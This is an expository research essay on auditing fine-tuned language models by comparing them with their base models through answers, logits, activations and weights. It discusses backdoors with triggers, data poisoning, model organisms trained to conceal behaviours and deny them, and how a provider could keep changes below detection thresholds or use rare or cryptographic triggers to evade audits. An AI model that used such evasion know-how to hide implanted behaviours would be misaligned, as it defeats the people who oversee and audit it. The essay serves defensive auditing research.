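# Can developers train models to pass a comparison with their base model?

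## What the audit compares and who might want it to find nothing

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of general text. Most then train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples so that it follows instructions, keeps to a certain tone or handles a field such as law or medicine. This further training is called fine-tuning. The original model is called the base model, and the resulting model is called a fine-tune.

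Companies often fine-tune openly published models and upload the results to public hubs, others build products on them, and some large providers sell fine-tuning as a service. Anyone who receives a fine-tuned model may want to know what the extra training put into it, and if they also have the base model, they can compare the two. Researchers call this study of what changed between two related models model diffing. The auditor compares the model under audit, called the suspect, with a reference, which is normally the suspect's own base model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) give a common reason for this approach in *Diff Mining*. Fine-tuning typically takes only a small fraction of the computation used in the original training, so they expect it mostly to reweight behaviours the model already had. It is unclear whether a developer could implant a behaviour and keep the difference so small,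 or so hard to interpret, that the comparison finds nothing.

### A model that brings up whales

Auditors worry most about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a certain input, the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built a harmless example. Their model answers questions normally. If the prompt contains a certain code word, the model still answers the question but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. It did so on 94% of prompts with the code word and on none without it.

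A trigger can be a topic rather than a code word. In another of their models, any question about classical music prompts an answer about whales. The same construction can make a model comply with dangerous requests that it would otherwise refuse. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a person planting a backdoor wants a high success rate when the trigger is present, and unchanged behaviour and capabilities when it is not. Ordinary testing can therefore miss the backdoor. An auditor who does not know the code word could ask the whale model thousands of questions without getting an answer about whales.

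Comparing the model with its base can get around this, because fine-tuning rarely changes only what the developer intended. The whale model may still lean slightly towards whales on ordinary text, such as unrelated web pages that contain no trigger, though not enough for the word to come up. We call such a sign of an implanted behaviour on ordinary text a trace.

### Answers, logits, activations and weights

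The simplest comparison is to give both models the same prompts and look for differences in their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, did this with 1,000 prompts from real users and had another language model note the differences and group them. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the procedure found undocumented changes in style. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the older one. The procedure failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. It found shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning, but missed the assumption about gender because it didn't show in any answer to those prompts.

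Behind every answer stand the logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before a further step turns the scores into probabilities. For a text $x$ and a candidate token $v$, Kocher and colleagues take the difference

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tune}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. A positive value means that fine-tuning raised the score of that token. Suppose the base model gives "whale" a probability of one in a million at some point in a web page, and fine-tuning raises its logit by 2 and leaves the rest alone. The probability becomes about seven in a million. Somebody sampling at that point would wait, on average, for well over a hundred thousand draws before the word appeared, yet the logit difference is plain at once. The two models must share a vocabulary of tokens for the subtraction to make sense.

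Activations are the internal numbers a model computes while it reads a text. Most comparisons use the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The auditor runs both models on the same text, subtracts one vector from the other at the same layer and position, and often averages the differences over many texts. The result is a long list of unlabeled numbers, so the auditor needs another tool to translate it into words.

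Finally, the auditor can compare the weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Subtracting each of the base model's weight matrices from the matching matrix in the fine-tune gives the weight difference. The subtraction requires no text, so the auditor doesn't have to happen on prompts that reveal a change. As with activations, the hard part is interpreting the result.

An auditor's access determines how much of this they can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses nearly the same scale and explicitly places access to the weights at the white-box end.

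| What the auditor compares | What the auditor needs from both models | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Permission to send prompts and read replies | Black-box |
| Logits | Scores or log-probabilities for possible next tokens | Grey-box |
| Activations | A view of the internal vectors as the model reads | Grey-box for some, white-box for all |
| Weights | The weight files | White-box, or a public download |

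Outside evaluators of frontier models often get only the top row, at the developer's discretion. They also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside bodies had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Developers have some reason to be careful about access, since an outsider can work out details of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities. But if a model is openly published, anyone can download it and, in many cases, its base, and run all four comparisons.

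### Whether it changed, what changed, and whether it matters

Auditors use these comparisons to answer rather different questions, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

Sometimes the auditor only wants to know whether the model has changed. A customer who pays for access to a named model may suspect that the provider has secretly replaced or altered it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) treats this as a statistical test of whether two services give the same distribution of responses to every prompt, and looks for changes in the log-probabilities of a single output token. The reasoning is that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so almost any prompt should reveal it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found log-probabilities a much stronger signal than sampled text, when the service provides them. To evade such a test, a developer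 would have to make the altered model statistically indistinguishable from the original.

The test has little point for a model that its maker openly presents as a fine-tune, because every useful fine-tune differs from its base. *SilentCall* (2026), a work on hidden backdoors in openly published models, states, "Fine-tuning always moves the weights, so movement alone means nothing."

The auditor then has to describe what changed, not just say whether something did. Kocher and colleagues point out that a real suspect may have several unknown behaviours at once, some harmless, such as a new writing style, and some not, and that the signal of any one of them may be weak. If the whale model were a medical assistant, its differences from the base would include clinical vocabulary, shorter sentences and more cautious phrasing as well as the whale behaviour. A developer could evade the audit even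 with a large difference between the models, as long as nobody could identify the whale behaviour in it.

Judging whether a change is harmful is harder still, because a description of the change is not enough to tell. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the fine-tuning dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked it for a risk score. They tested it on eight attacks from the literature and five benign fine-tunes, auditing each twenty times. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When it could only question the two models and not see the data, it caught 1.4%. Several of the attacked models behaved well unless prompted in a particular way, for instance in a cipher that only the training data revealed.

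There were a hundred benign audits for each set of tools, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. When Egler and colleagues allowed none, the detection rate fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. The agent also ran on a 2025 model, and a current one might do better. But a better agent would not solve the whole problem. Innocent fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, and in some of its apparent false alarms, the agent had found a real weakness in a model that nobody had attacked. A developer facing this kind of audit can therefore leave the change visible and rely on it looking like an ordinary side effect.

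### Who is on the other side

An audit that works against one adversary may be useless against another, so it helps to distinguish adversaries by what they control.

A customer of a fine-tuning service controls only the training data. *Localize-and-Detect (2026)* describes a similar adversary, who slips bad examples into a larger dataset but cannot alter the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the examples. The customer in Egler and colleagues' study writes the whole dataset but is otherwise in much the same position, because the provider runs the training. Even so, data alone can plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made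 up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The backdoor was a crude one that made the model write gibberish. In their fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

The owner of a model has much more control, and can decide how the training runs, edit the weights afterwards, and try out the auditor's comparisons before publishing anything. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, draws a similar line in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, between data poisoning, where the attacker controls some of the training examples, and model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model and its parameters. However, NIST counts public fine-tuning services as a form of control over the model. That grouping doesn't fit an audit by comparison well, because the customer causes the weights to change but has no say in how.

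The party under audit may also choose the reference. Suppose the owner hands over both the suspect model and a "base model" that already brings up whales at the code word. The comparison may work perfectly and still find no whales, because both models have the same behavior. Egler and colleagues and Petrowitsch and colleagues all assume that the original model is harmless. Against such an owner, the auditor needs an attested base, meaning that someone other than the party under audit vouches for its identity.

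A result in one of these cases does not establish the same result in the other. Petrowitsch and colleagues made variants of their backdoored models that certain comparisons fail to detect, but doing so took control over the training procedure or the weights. This is a risk for someone downloading a stranger's model, but it does not show that a customer who can only upload examples could do the same. Conversely, a method that reliably catches poisoned data has been tested only against attackers who could not adjust the training to evade it. Auditors also have different information in the two cases. A provider checking a customer's job knows for certain which model the job started from and has the dataset, which Egler and colleagues found to be one of the most useful things to examine. Someone checking a download usually has neither the dataset nor that certainty about the starting model.

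### Why auditors practise on models built for the purpose

Testing whether an audit works requires knowing what it should find, and nobody fully knows that for a deployed model. Researchers therefore make model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known odd behaviour, and see whether an auditor can find it. The whale model is one example. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 model organisms that have 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery and secret political loyalties, and trained the models not to confess when asked.

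Organisms also let researchers check for false alarms. Petrowitsch and colleagues paired each backdoored model with a control trained on the same prompts, including the code word, but always with normal answers. If comparing the control with the base also pointed to whales, the method would be reacting to the training material and not to the backdoor. The controls showed that two of their apparent detections were false alarms.

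A model organism is only a stand-in, and how good a stand-in it is depends on how its developers trained it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) implanted the same behaviours using seven training methods, adjusting the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often. The tools for reading the models' internals still did far better on some versions than on others, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one behaviour to the next. A tool's good score on organisms trained by a single method may therefore be due more to that method than to the tool.

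Careless training can leave an obvious clue in one model organism and hide the implanted behaviour behind general damage in another. Many researchers suspect that organisms are too easy, but lowering every score would not correct for both effects. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two organisms that show the implanted behaviour equally often, 71% of the time, although one chats normally and the other falls into repeating itself. In a set of 19 organisms, one common tool for turning activations into words tended to do better on those that had kept more of the base model's general ability.

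Scoring also relies on knowledge that real auditors lack. Petrowitsch and colleagues measure how high a word like "whale" ranks in a method's output, which requires knowing to look for whales. They say this measure is for comparing methods, not for detecting hidden behaviours. Some recent work tries to go beyond planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests its audit on pairs of models that differ only in one hidden behaviour, then on seven AuditBench models, and finally on openly published models with hidden behaviours that nobody planted.

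Model organisms are better evidence that evasion is possible than that it is difficult. If one passes a comparison with its base model, that shows evasion is possible, at least for someone who can do what its maker could and at that model size, which was four billion parameters in Petrowitsch and colleagues' case. Failures show much less, because most makers weren't trying to hide anything from such a comparison.

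## How many sampled answers it takes to see a change

A language model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. An auditor who can only read replies has to judge from a sample whether the suspect model answers differently from the reference or whether a few odd replies occurred by chance. No method can do this reliably with fewer than a certain number of replies. That number depends on how much evidence the average reply provides, which the KL divergence measures.

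### Evidence per answer

Suppose the reference gives the answer $y$ to some prompt with probability $P(y)$, and the suspect gives it with probability $Q(y)$. If $y$ is twice as likely from the suspect, then receiving it is some evidence of a change, and the logarithm of $Q(y)/P(y)$ measures how much. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the suspect's answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

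The divergence is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is zero if the two models answer alike and positive otherwise. Swapping the two models changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. If the auditor sends many different prompts, the relevant value is the average over all of them.

Suppose the reference recommends a certain brand of phone in 1% of its answers and the suspect in 2%. Each answer with the recommendation adds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, of evidence for a change. Each answer without it subtracts about 0.0102 nats, because such answers are slightly more common from the reference. The average over the suspect's answers is 0.02 × 0.69 minus 0.98 × 0.0102, or about 0.0039 nats per answer.

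Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, turns this into a procedure. The auditor multiplies together the ratios $Q(y)/P(y)$ as the answers arrive and declares a change once the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed false-alarm rate. Wald's original test also has a lower limit, at which the auditor stops and accepts that nothing has changed. If the answers come from the reference, the product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 100, so the auditor can check the product after every answer without raising the false-alarm rate above $\alpha$.

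In logarithms, the auditor has to collect $\log(1/\alpha)$ nats, and each answer from a changed model brings in $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ on average. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, give the resulting bound on the expected number of answers $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\tau]\;\ge\;\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)}.$$

This bound holds for every test that keeps false alarms within the allowed rate at all times and is certain to detect the change eventually. Wald's test comes close to the bound when $\alpha$ is small.

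At $\alpha=0.01$ the auditor needs 4.6 nats, so detecting the phone habit takes about 1,180 answers. If the suspect recommends the phone in 1.5% of answers instead of 2%, the number rises to about 4,200. For small changes in a habit like this one, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so if a developer halves the change, the auditor needs about four times as many answers.

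The auditor can further reduce the number of answers needed by choosing better prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely. When the model always picks its top token, rounding and small hardware variations decide between the two. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie. If the reference gives each token half the time and the suspect always gives the same one, each answer provides log 2 of evidence, and seven answers are enough at $\alpha=0.01$. In tests on nine open models, the researchers used five such prompts and sampled each three times. For models changed by a single step of fine-tuning, the test scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a broken tie shows only that the weights have changed, which is already known for an openly declared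 fine-tune.

### The arithmetic of rare triggers

All the evidence of a backdoor can be in the answers to a few prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the two models answer all others identically. Suppose also that the trigger raises some habit from 10% to 70% of answers, so that each answer to a triggered prompt gives an auditor about 1 nat of evidence on average. The average over all prompts is about 0.0001 nats per answer, and the auditor needs about 46,000 answers at $\alpha=0.01$. An auditor who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt and needs about five answers.

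Even 46,000 is an optimistic estimate, because calculating the ratios requires knowing how the suspect model answers triggered prompts. It applies to someone who knows what the backdoor looks like but can't choose the prompts, such as someone reading a log of past conversations. A more blatant backdoor makes each triggered answer more informative, but the auditor must still encounter the trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how many prompts that takes when the trigger is present in one prompt in 1,000. The auditor encounters it after 1,000 prompts on average, but needs 2,996 prompts for a 95% chance of encountering it and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

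Auditors who don't know the trigger can try to guess it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, study this problem for systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the trigger is one of $M$ possible situations. Each sample from the right situation provides $\beta$ nats of information, and samples from the other situations provide none. They prove that the auditor needs a number of samples proportional to $M/\beta$, even when choosing each query based on earlier results. The constants in their proof give a minimum of about $0.9\,M/\beta$ samples if the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss must add up to at most one third.

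If the trigger is a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 and is worth 1 nat, the search takes at least about 44,000 answers. A two-token trigger could be any of 2.5 billion pairs, which raises the minimum to over two billion answers. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one.

These are worst cases. A real trigger may be a topic or company name that a sensible auditor would try early, and a real fine-tune may leave traces on prompts without the trigger. An auditor who can read logits could measure those traces directly instead of sampling answers until they appear. But a developer could also use cryptography to make the trigger infeasible to find by search.

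A provider can also alter only some answers without using a trigger, by sending a random share of requests to a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists this as one way to make audits harder. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, test for it by asking for random digits and strings, since models have characteristic biases when they try to be random. Halving the share of altered answers roughly doubles the number of queries needed. With 30% of answers coming from another model, their audit caught the change 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, counting only pairs of models whose answers differed enough for the test to work. Random substitution helps a provider less than a secret trigger does, because every prompt has the same chance of drawing an altered answer, so the auditor can keep asking.

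### A game between provider and auditor

So far the change has been fixed in advance, but a developer who expects an audit can choose it with the test in mind. Harris and colleagues treat this choice as a game. The auditor has approved a reference model, but the provider may serve a different one. The provider earns a reward, such as profit, from every answer until the auditor's test declares a change and the service stops. The auditor loses one point for each of these answers and must keep the false-alarm rate below $\alpha$.

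The provider's expected total is the average reward per answer times the expected number of answers before detection. Against the best possible test, the bound above gives that number when $\alpha$ is small, so the total is about

$$\log(1/\alpha)\cdot\frac{\text{average reward}}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{served model},\ \text{reference})}.$$

The provider has no control over $\alpha$, so the best it can do is to make the fraction as large as possible. Call the largest achievable value $\beta^*$. No model can then have an average reward above $\beta^*$ times its divergence, and the best model has exactly that much. In other words, the best model also maximises

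$$\text{average reward}-\beta^*\cdot\mathrm{KL}(\text{served model},\ \text{reference}).$$

This is KL-regularised fine-tuning, which developers routinely use in reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its starting point. The auditor's best reply is Wald's test of the reference against the fine-tuned model. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

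In this game, the coefficient $\beta^*$ is the most reward the provider can get per nat of evidence it gives away. If it were 2 dollars per nat, a provider facing an auditor with $\alpha=0.01$ would expect to make about 9 dollars before detection. If the auditor lowered $\alpha$ to 0.0001 to be more careful, the provider would expect to make twice as much, because the test would need twice as much evidence. In ordinary fine-tuning, developers usually set the coefficient by trial and error. Honest developers use the same objective for their own reasons, so using it is not evidence that someone is trying to evade an audit.

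The game rests on strong assumptions, including that the provider loses a little on every answer if it serves the reference unchanged, for example because of running or training costs. The size of this loss strongly affects how long the provider can avoid detection. Suppose the rewards of the reference's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At $\alpha=0.01$, the provider's best model lasts about 230 answers if the average loss is 0.1 per answer, and about 23,000 if it is 0.01. A provider who can profit from a very slight change can stay hidden for a long time, even against a perfect test.

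The auditor must also know the provider's aim, because the test requires calculating how likely each reply is under the model the provider would want to serve. That calculation depends on the reward, the prompts and the reference. The auditor's prediction of this model doesn't have to be exact. Harris and colleagues prove that the test eventually catches any served model that is closer, in KL divergence, to the model the auditor expects than to the reference. But a provider with a different aim may serve a model that doesn't meet this condition. For example, an auditor testing for padded answers has no guarantee of catching a model that praises a politician when a code word appears.

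### Catching a provider that pads its answers

Harris and colleagues tried the test on a provider that hosts an openly published model and charges by the token. Such a company can earn more by secretly fine-tuning the model to write longer text. The only prompt was "Once upon a time", and the reward was the number of characters in the story. They lowered the reward so that its average for the reference was slightly below zero, and called this shortfall the margin.

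The provider and the auditor each trained a long-winded model from the same reference model. The auditor saw only stories from the provider's model, and compared how likely each story was under the auditor's own long-winded model and under the reference. Two other tests were run for comparison. One used the provider's actual model, which a real auditor wouldn't have, so it shows the fastest possible detection. The other, a simpler baseline, averaged the evidence over a range of models trained with different coefficients. The table gives the average number of stories before detection over 100 trials, with the false-alarm rate in brackets. The target false-alarm rate was 5%.

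| Model and margin | Auditor's own model | Provider's actual model | Range of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 1.08 (0%) | 1.00 (0%) | 1.02 (9%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.01 | 6.61 (6%) | 2.49 (4%) | 20.36 (20%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1 | 5.31 (1%) | 1.89 (3%) | 9.47 (15%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.2 | 4.40 (3%) | 1.75 (4%) | 6.23 (9%) |

The auditor detected the smaller model in four to seven stories without having seen it before, and the larger one almost at once. Both the auditor's test and the baseline relied on knowing the motive, because the researchers had trained the baseline's models for length too. The baseline took longer on Llama at every margin, even though it raised false alarms more readily, which suggests that the coefficient from the game gives a faster test than a spread of coefficients. The baseline's excess of false alarms is odd, because averaging likelihood ratios should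 in theory keep them within the same 5% limit. The probabilities used for scoring may not have exactly matched those that produced the text.

So few answers were needed partly because the stories were long. Evidence adds up over tokens, so a difference of 0.003 nats per token comes to 3 nats over a thousand tokens, which is about what a 5% test needs. A provider who changes one word in a short answer leaves much less evidence. The experiment also used a single prompt and an incentive that affected every answer, which is nearly the opposite of a hidden change that appears only on a rare trigger.

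### When the auditor has no suspect behaviour in mind

Most auditors won't know the motive, but some tests can learn what to look for as they go. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) score both models' answers for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from past scores how the two models differ and bets on the next batch. The winnings multiply from batch to batch, and the auditor declares a change when they reach $1/\alpha$. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar running product to catch providers that overstate how many tokens they produced.

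Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, with a false alarm rate below 5%. The auditor doesn't have to predict how the scores will change, but does have to choose what to score, and a toxicity score would be of little use against the whale model.

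Their test also lets the auditor set a tolerance, so that small changes don't count. Audits of real services need some such allowance because honest providers serve the same model with different sampling settings, repetition penalties or default system prompts, often without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusts for shifts that affect all the answers together, then counts the individual answers that still look unusual. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% with 200 requests. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, API-TAIL detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

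Two older tests, calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, caught none of the 10% swaps they were tested on. With ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* also never flagged a service that took 10% of its answers from the previous release of the same model, as served on the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. When the share was 25%, *API-TAIL* with 200 requests flagged 7% of cases. A test that tolerates honest variation will also miss some dishonest swaps. A test of a declared fine-tune would have to tolerate much more variation, because the fine-tune's answers are supposed to differ from its base model's.

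### What a small difference rules out

A small KL divergence limits how much the average harm score can differ between the two models. If the score runs from 0 to 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference over the tested prompts to at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. In the earlier example of a trigger in one prompt out of 10,000, the average divergence was 0.0001 nats, so the share of harmful answers over all tested prompts can rise by at most 0.7 percentage points.

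There is no such protection on the triggered prompts themselves. The model could give a harmful answer to every one of them, and the average would barely move. Someone who knows the trigger can also use it as often as they like, so its rarity in testing doesn't show how often it will appear in use. Triggers can become common without anyone planning it, too. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on very few snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives where it always snows.

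Srivastava also calculates a minimum error for such a case. Suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt out of 10,000 but in every prompt after release, and raises the harm score from 0 to 1. With 1,600 test prompts, any method of estimating the harm after release will be off by at least 0.2 on average, either for the backdoored model or for a safe one that looks the same in testing.

The limit on the average also depends on harm having a maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the case where it has none, as part of studying whether a KL penalty can keep a model safe while it trains on a flawed reward. If the base model's outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme, a fine-tuned model can have an arbitrarily extreme average outcome with an arbitrarily small divergence, by making the very worst outcomes slightly more common. If extreme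 outcomes become rarer quickly enough, a small divergence does keep the average close to the base model's. The reward models tested in the paper mostly seemed to be of this safer kind, but the harm an AI agent can do with access to a company's servers may not be.

The number of answers needed also depends on how unusual the harmful answer is for the base model. Kwa and colleagues consider a model that behaves like its base 99% of the time and otherwise produces a string that the base would almost never write. Its divergence from the base is about 13 nats, so the first such string would expose the model, although the auditor would need to sample about a hundred answers to see one. Comparing answers is therefore much better at exposing bizarre behaviour than bad advice that the base model already gives sometimes.

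Larger tests and extrapolation can narrow part of the gap. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a given behaviour, and uses the highest probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can shift the probability of a harmful answer, but that estimates over many prompts predict the risk on new ones well. Both approaches need test prompts that resemble those the model will receive in use. If a backdoor changes the model's answers only when its trigger is present, a test set without the trigger contains no prompts that make the backdoor behaviour more likely, so there is nothing to extrapolate from.

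## What activations on ordinary text reveal about a fine-tune

A fine-tune's activations can differ from its base model's even when the answers don't, because the shift may be too weak to change which word comes next. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple method that uses these differences, called the Activation Difference Lens. The auditor needs both models and some web pages, but doesn't need a trigger, the fine-tuning data or a guess about the behaviour.

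### From activations to words

The auditor takes 10,000 texts from a general corpus and runs both models on the first five tokens of each. At the middle layer, the auditor subtracts the base model's residual-stream vector from the fine-tune's and averages the result over all the texts, separately for each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{fine-tune}}_j(x_n)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\right)$$

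Here $h_j(x_n)$ is the vector at position $j$ of text $x_n$. Changes that vary from text to text point in many directions, so averaging mostly cancels them and leaves the shift common to every text. A shift that occurs only with a rare trigger, found in one text out of 10,000, would appear in the average at a ten-thousandth of its size. The lens can therefore reveal a triggered behaviour only if some of the shift also occurs on text without the trigger.

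One way to translate the five averages into words is the logit lens. At the end of its computation, a model normalises its last vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to the average difference, as if that were the model's last vector:

$$p=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar\delta_j)\right).$$

The tokens with the highest probabilities suggest what the difference is about. But a vector from the middle of the model isn't quite in the form that the last step normally receives, and Minder and colleagues got better results from Patchscope, which uses the fine-tuned model itself to decode the vector. The model reads a short prompt in which several words each appear twice with an arrow between them, followed by a question mark. At the question mark, the auditor replaces the model's middle-layer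 vector with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever word the inserted vector resembles. Because the example words affect the result, the researchers used three sets of them and kept only tokens that ranked high with all three. Another language model picked the scale that gave the most coherent list. Petrowitsch and colleagues also use the J-lens to decode the same kind of average.

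Patchscope's top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful" for a model that had learned false facts about baking, and "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for one trained to love cats. At the most informative position, a grading model that knew the topic judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tuning. Two other graders were stricter, but with all three, the difference between the two models' activations gave many more relevant tokens than the average activations of either model alone.

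The auditor rescales the difference to the usual size of an activation before inserting it, so its direction matters more than its length. A small difference can be as readable as a large one that points the same way. The difference is hard to read when it mixes many changes and no single topic stands out.

### Handing the results to an auditing agent

The auditor can also steer the model with the difference, adding a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to its activations at every token as it writes. This exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added. Minder and colleagues tried this on 20 everyday prompts, using roughly the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks, and the cat-loving model mentioned "cat coffee".

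An AI agent based on GPT-5 then received the decoded tokens and, for each of the 20 prompts, one steered and one normal answer. It could also send a few prompts of its own to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. It received no hints about the topic. A grading model, given the true objective, scored the description from 1 to 5.

The researchers tested this on 33 model organisms, made from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters:

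- Twenty had learned a set of false facts from synthetic documents, for example that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes.
- Six had learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. Such training can make a model behave badly on other topics too, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
- Six played a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word without revealing it.
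- The cat-loving model had acquired its preference from lists of numbers that never mentioned cats, an effect known as subliminal learning.

| What the agent had | Broad objective identified (grade 2 or more) | Detailed description (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| Normal answers and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a modest standard. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent could earn it by naming medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. That tells an auditor nothing new if the developer has already declared a medical fine-tune. The detailed grades are closer to what an auditor needs, but even with the lens, the agent reached them for fewer than a third of the organisms.

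Still, the lens mattered much more than the choice of agent. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with a weaker version that doesn't reason before answering, the agent with the lens identified the broad objective for 97% of the organisms in a single run, while the best agent limited to chat did so for 12%. A 2026 agent would probably learn more from chat, but it would start from the same answers, most of which show nothing unusual.

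The auditor doesn't need the model's immediate predecessor, either. Most of these organisms started from a chat model, which itself started from a purely pretrained one. For ten false-fact organisms, the researchers used the pretrained model as the reference instead, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The trace of the small, narrow fine-tuning was weaker amid this much broader training, but the agent's grades were about the same.

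Newer decoders produce sentences instead of lists of tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Earlier researchers had trained the pair on single activations, not differences, so the team first checked that it could describe the results of adding and subtracting activations. For example, they subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and added the one for "woman", which should give "queen". When they took the activations at the word itself, the descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one.

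The describing model was given the differences between secret-word models and their originals, and it named the word for most of the secret-word models. On emergent misalignment, it did better than a method limited to chat but worse than the best existing comparisons. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at those positions don't depend on what the user asks.

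### Why the trace is there

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, in which a model learns a bias that suits its training data and applies it where it doesn't belong. A model that always favours baking will predict the documents in the baking dataset slightly better, and training never penalises this bias because every document is about baking.

This explanation can be tested by taking the lean away. The researchers ran both models on the same text. In the fine-tune, they replaced the part of each middle-layer activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the matching part from the base model:

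$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{fine-tune}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^{2}}.$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of an activation along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. If the base model's activation measures 1 along that direction and the fine-tune's measures 5, the 5 becomes a 1 and the other directions don't change. The researchers then measured the change in loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. If the lean is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse on its fine-tuning data and better on ordinary text.

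They did this for three small models and three sets of false facts. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models. On ordinary web text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as predicted, but rose slightly for Gemma. The researchers also tried replacing other directions, taken from differences between unrelated activations. This had almost no effect on the Qwen and Llama models, but it raised Gemma's loss about as much as the first replacement had. They think fine-tuning had moved Gemma so far from its base that inserting any part of the base's activations did some damage.

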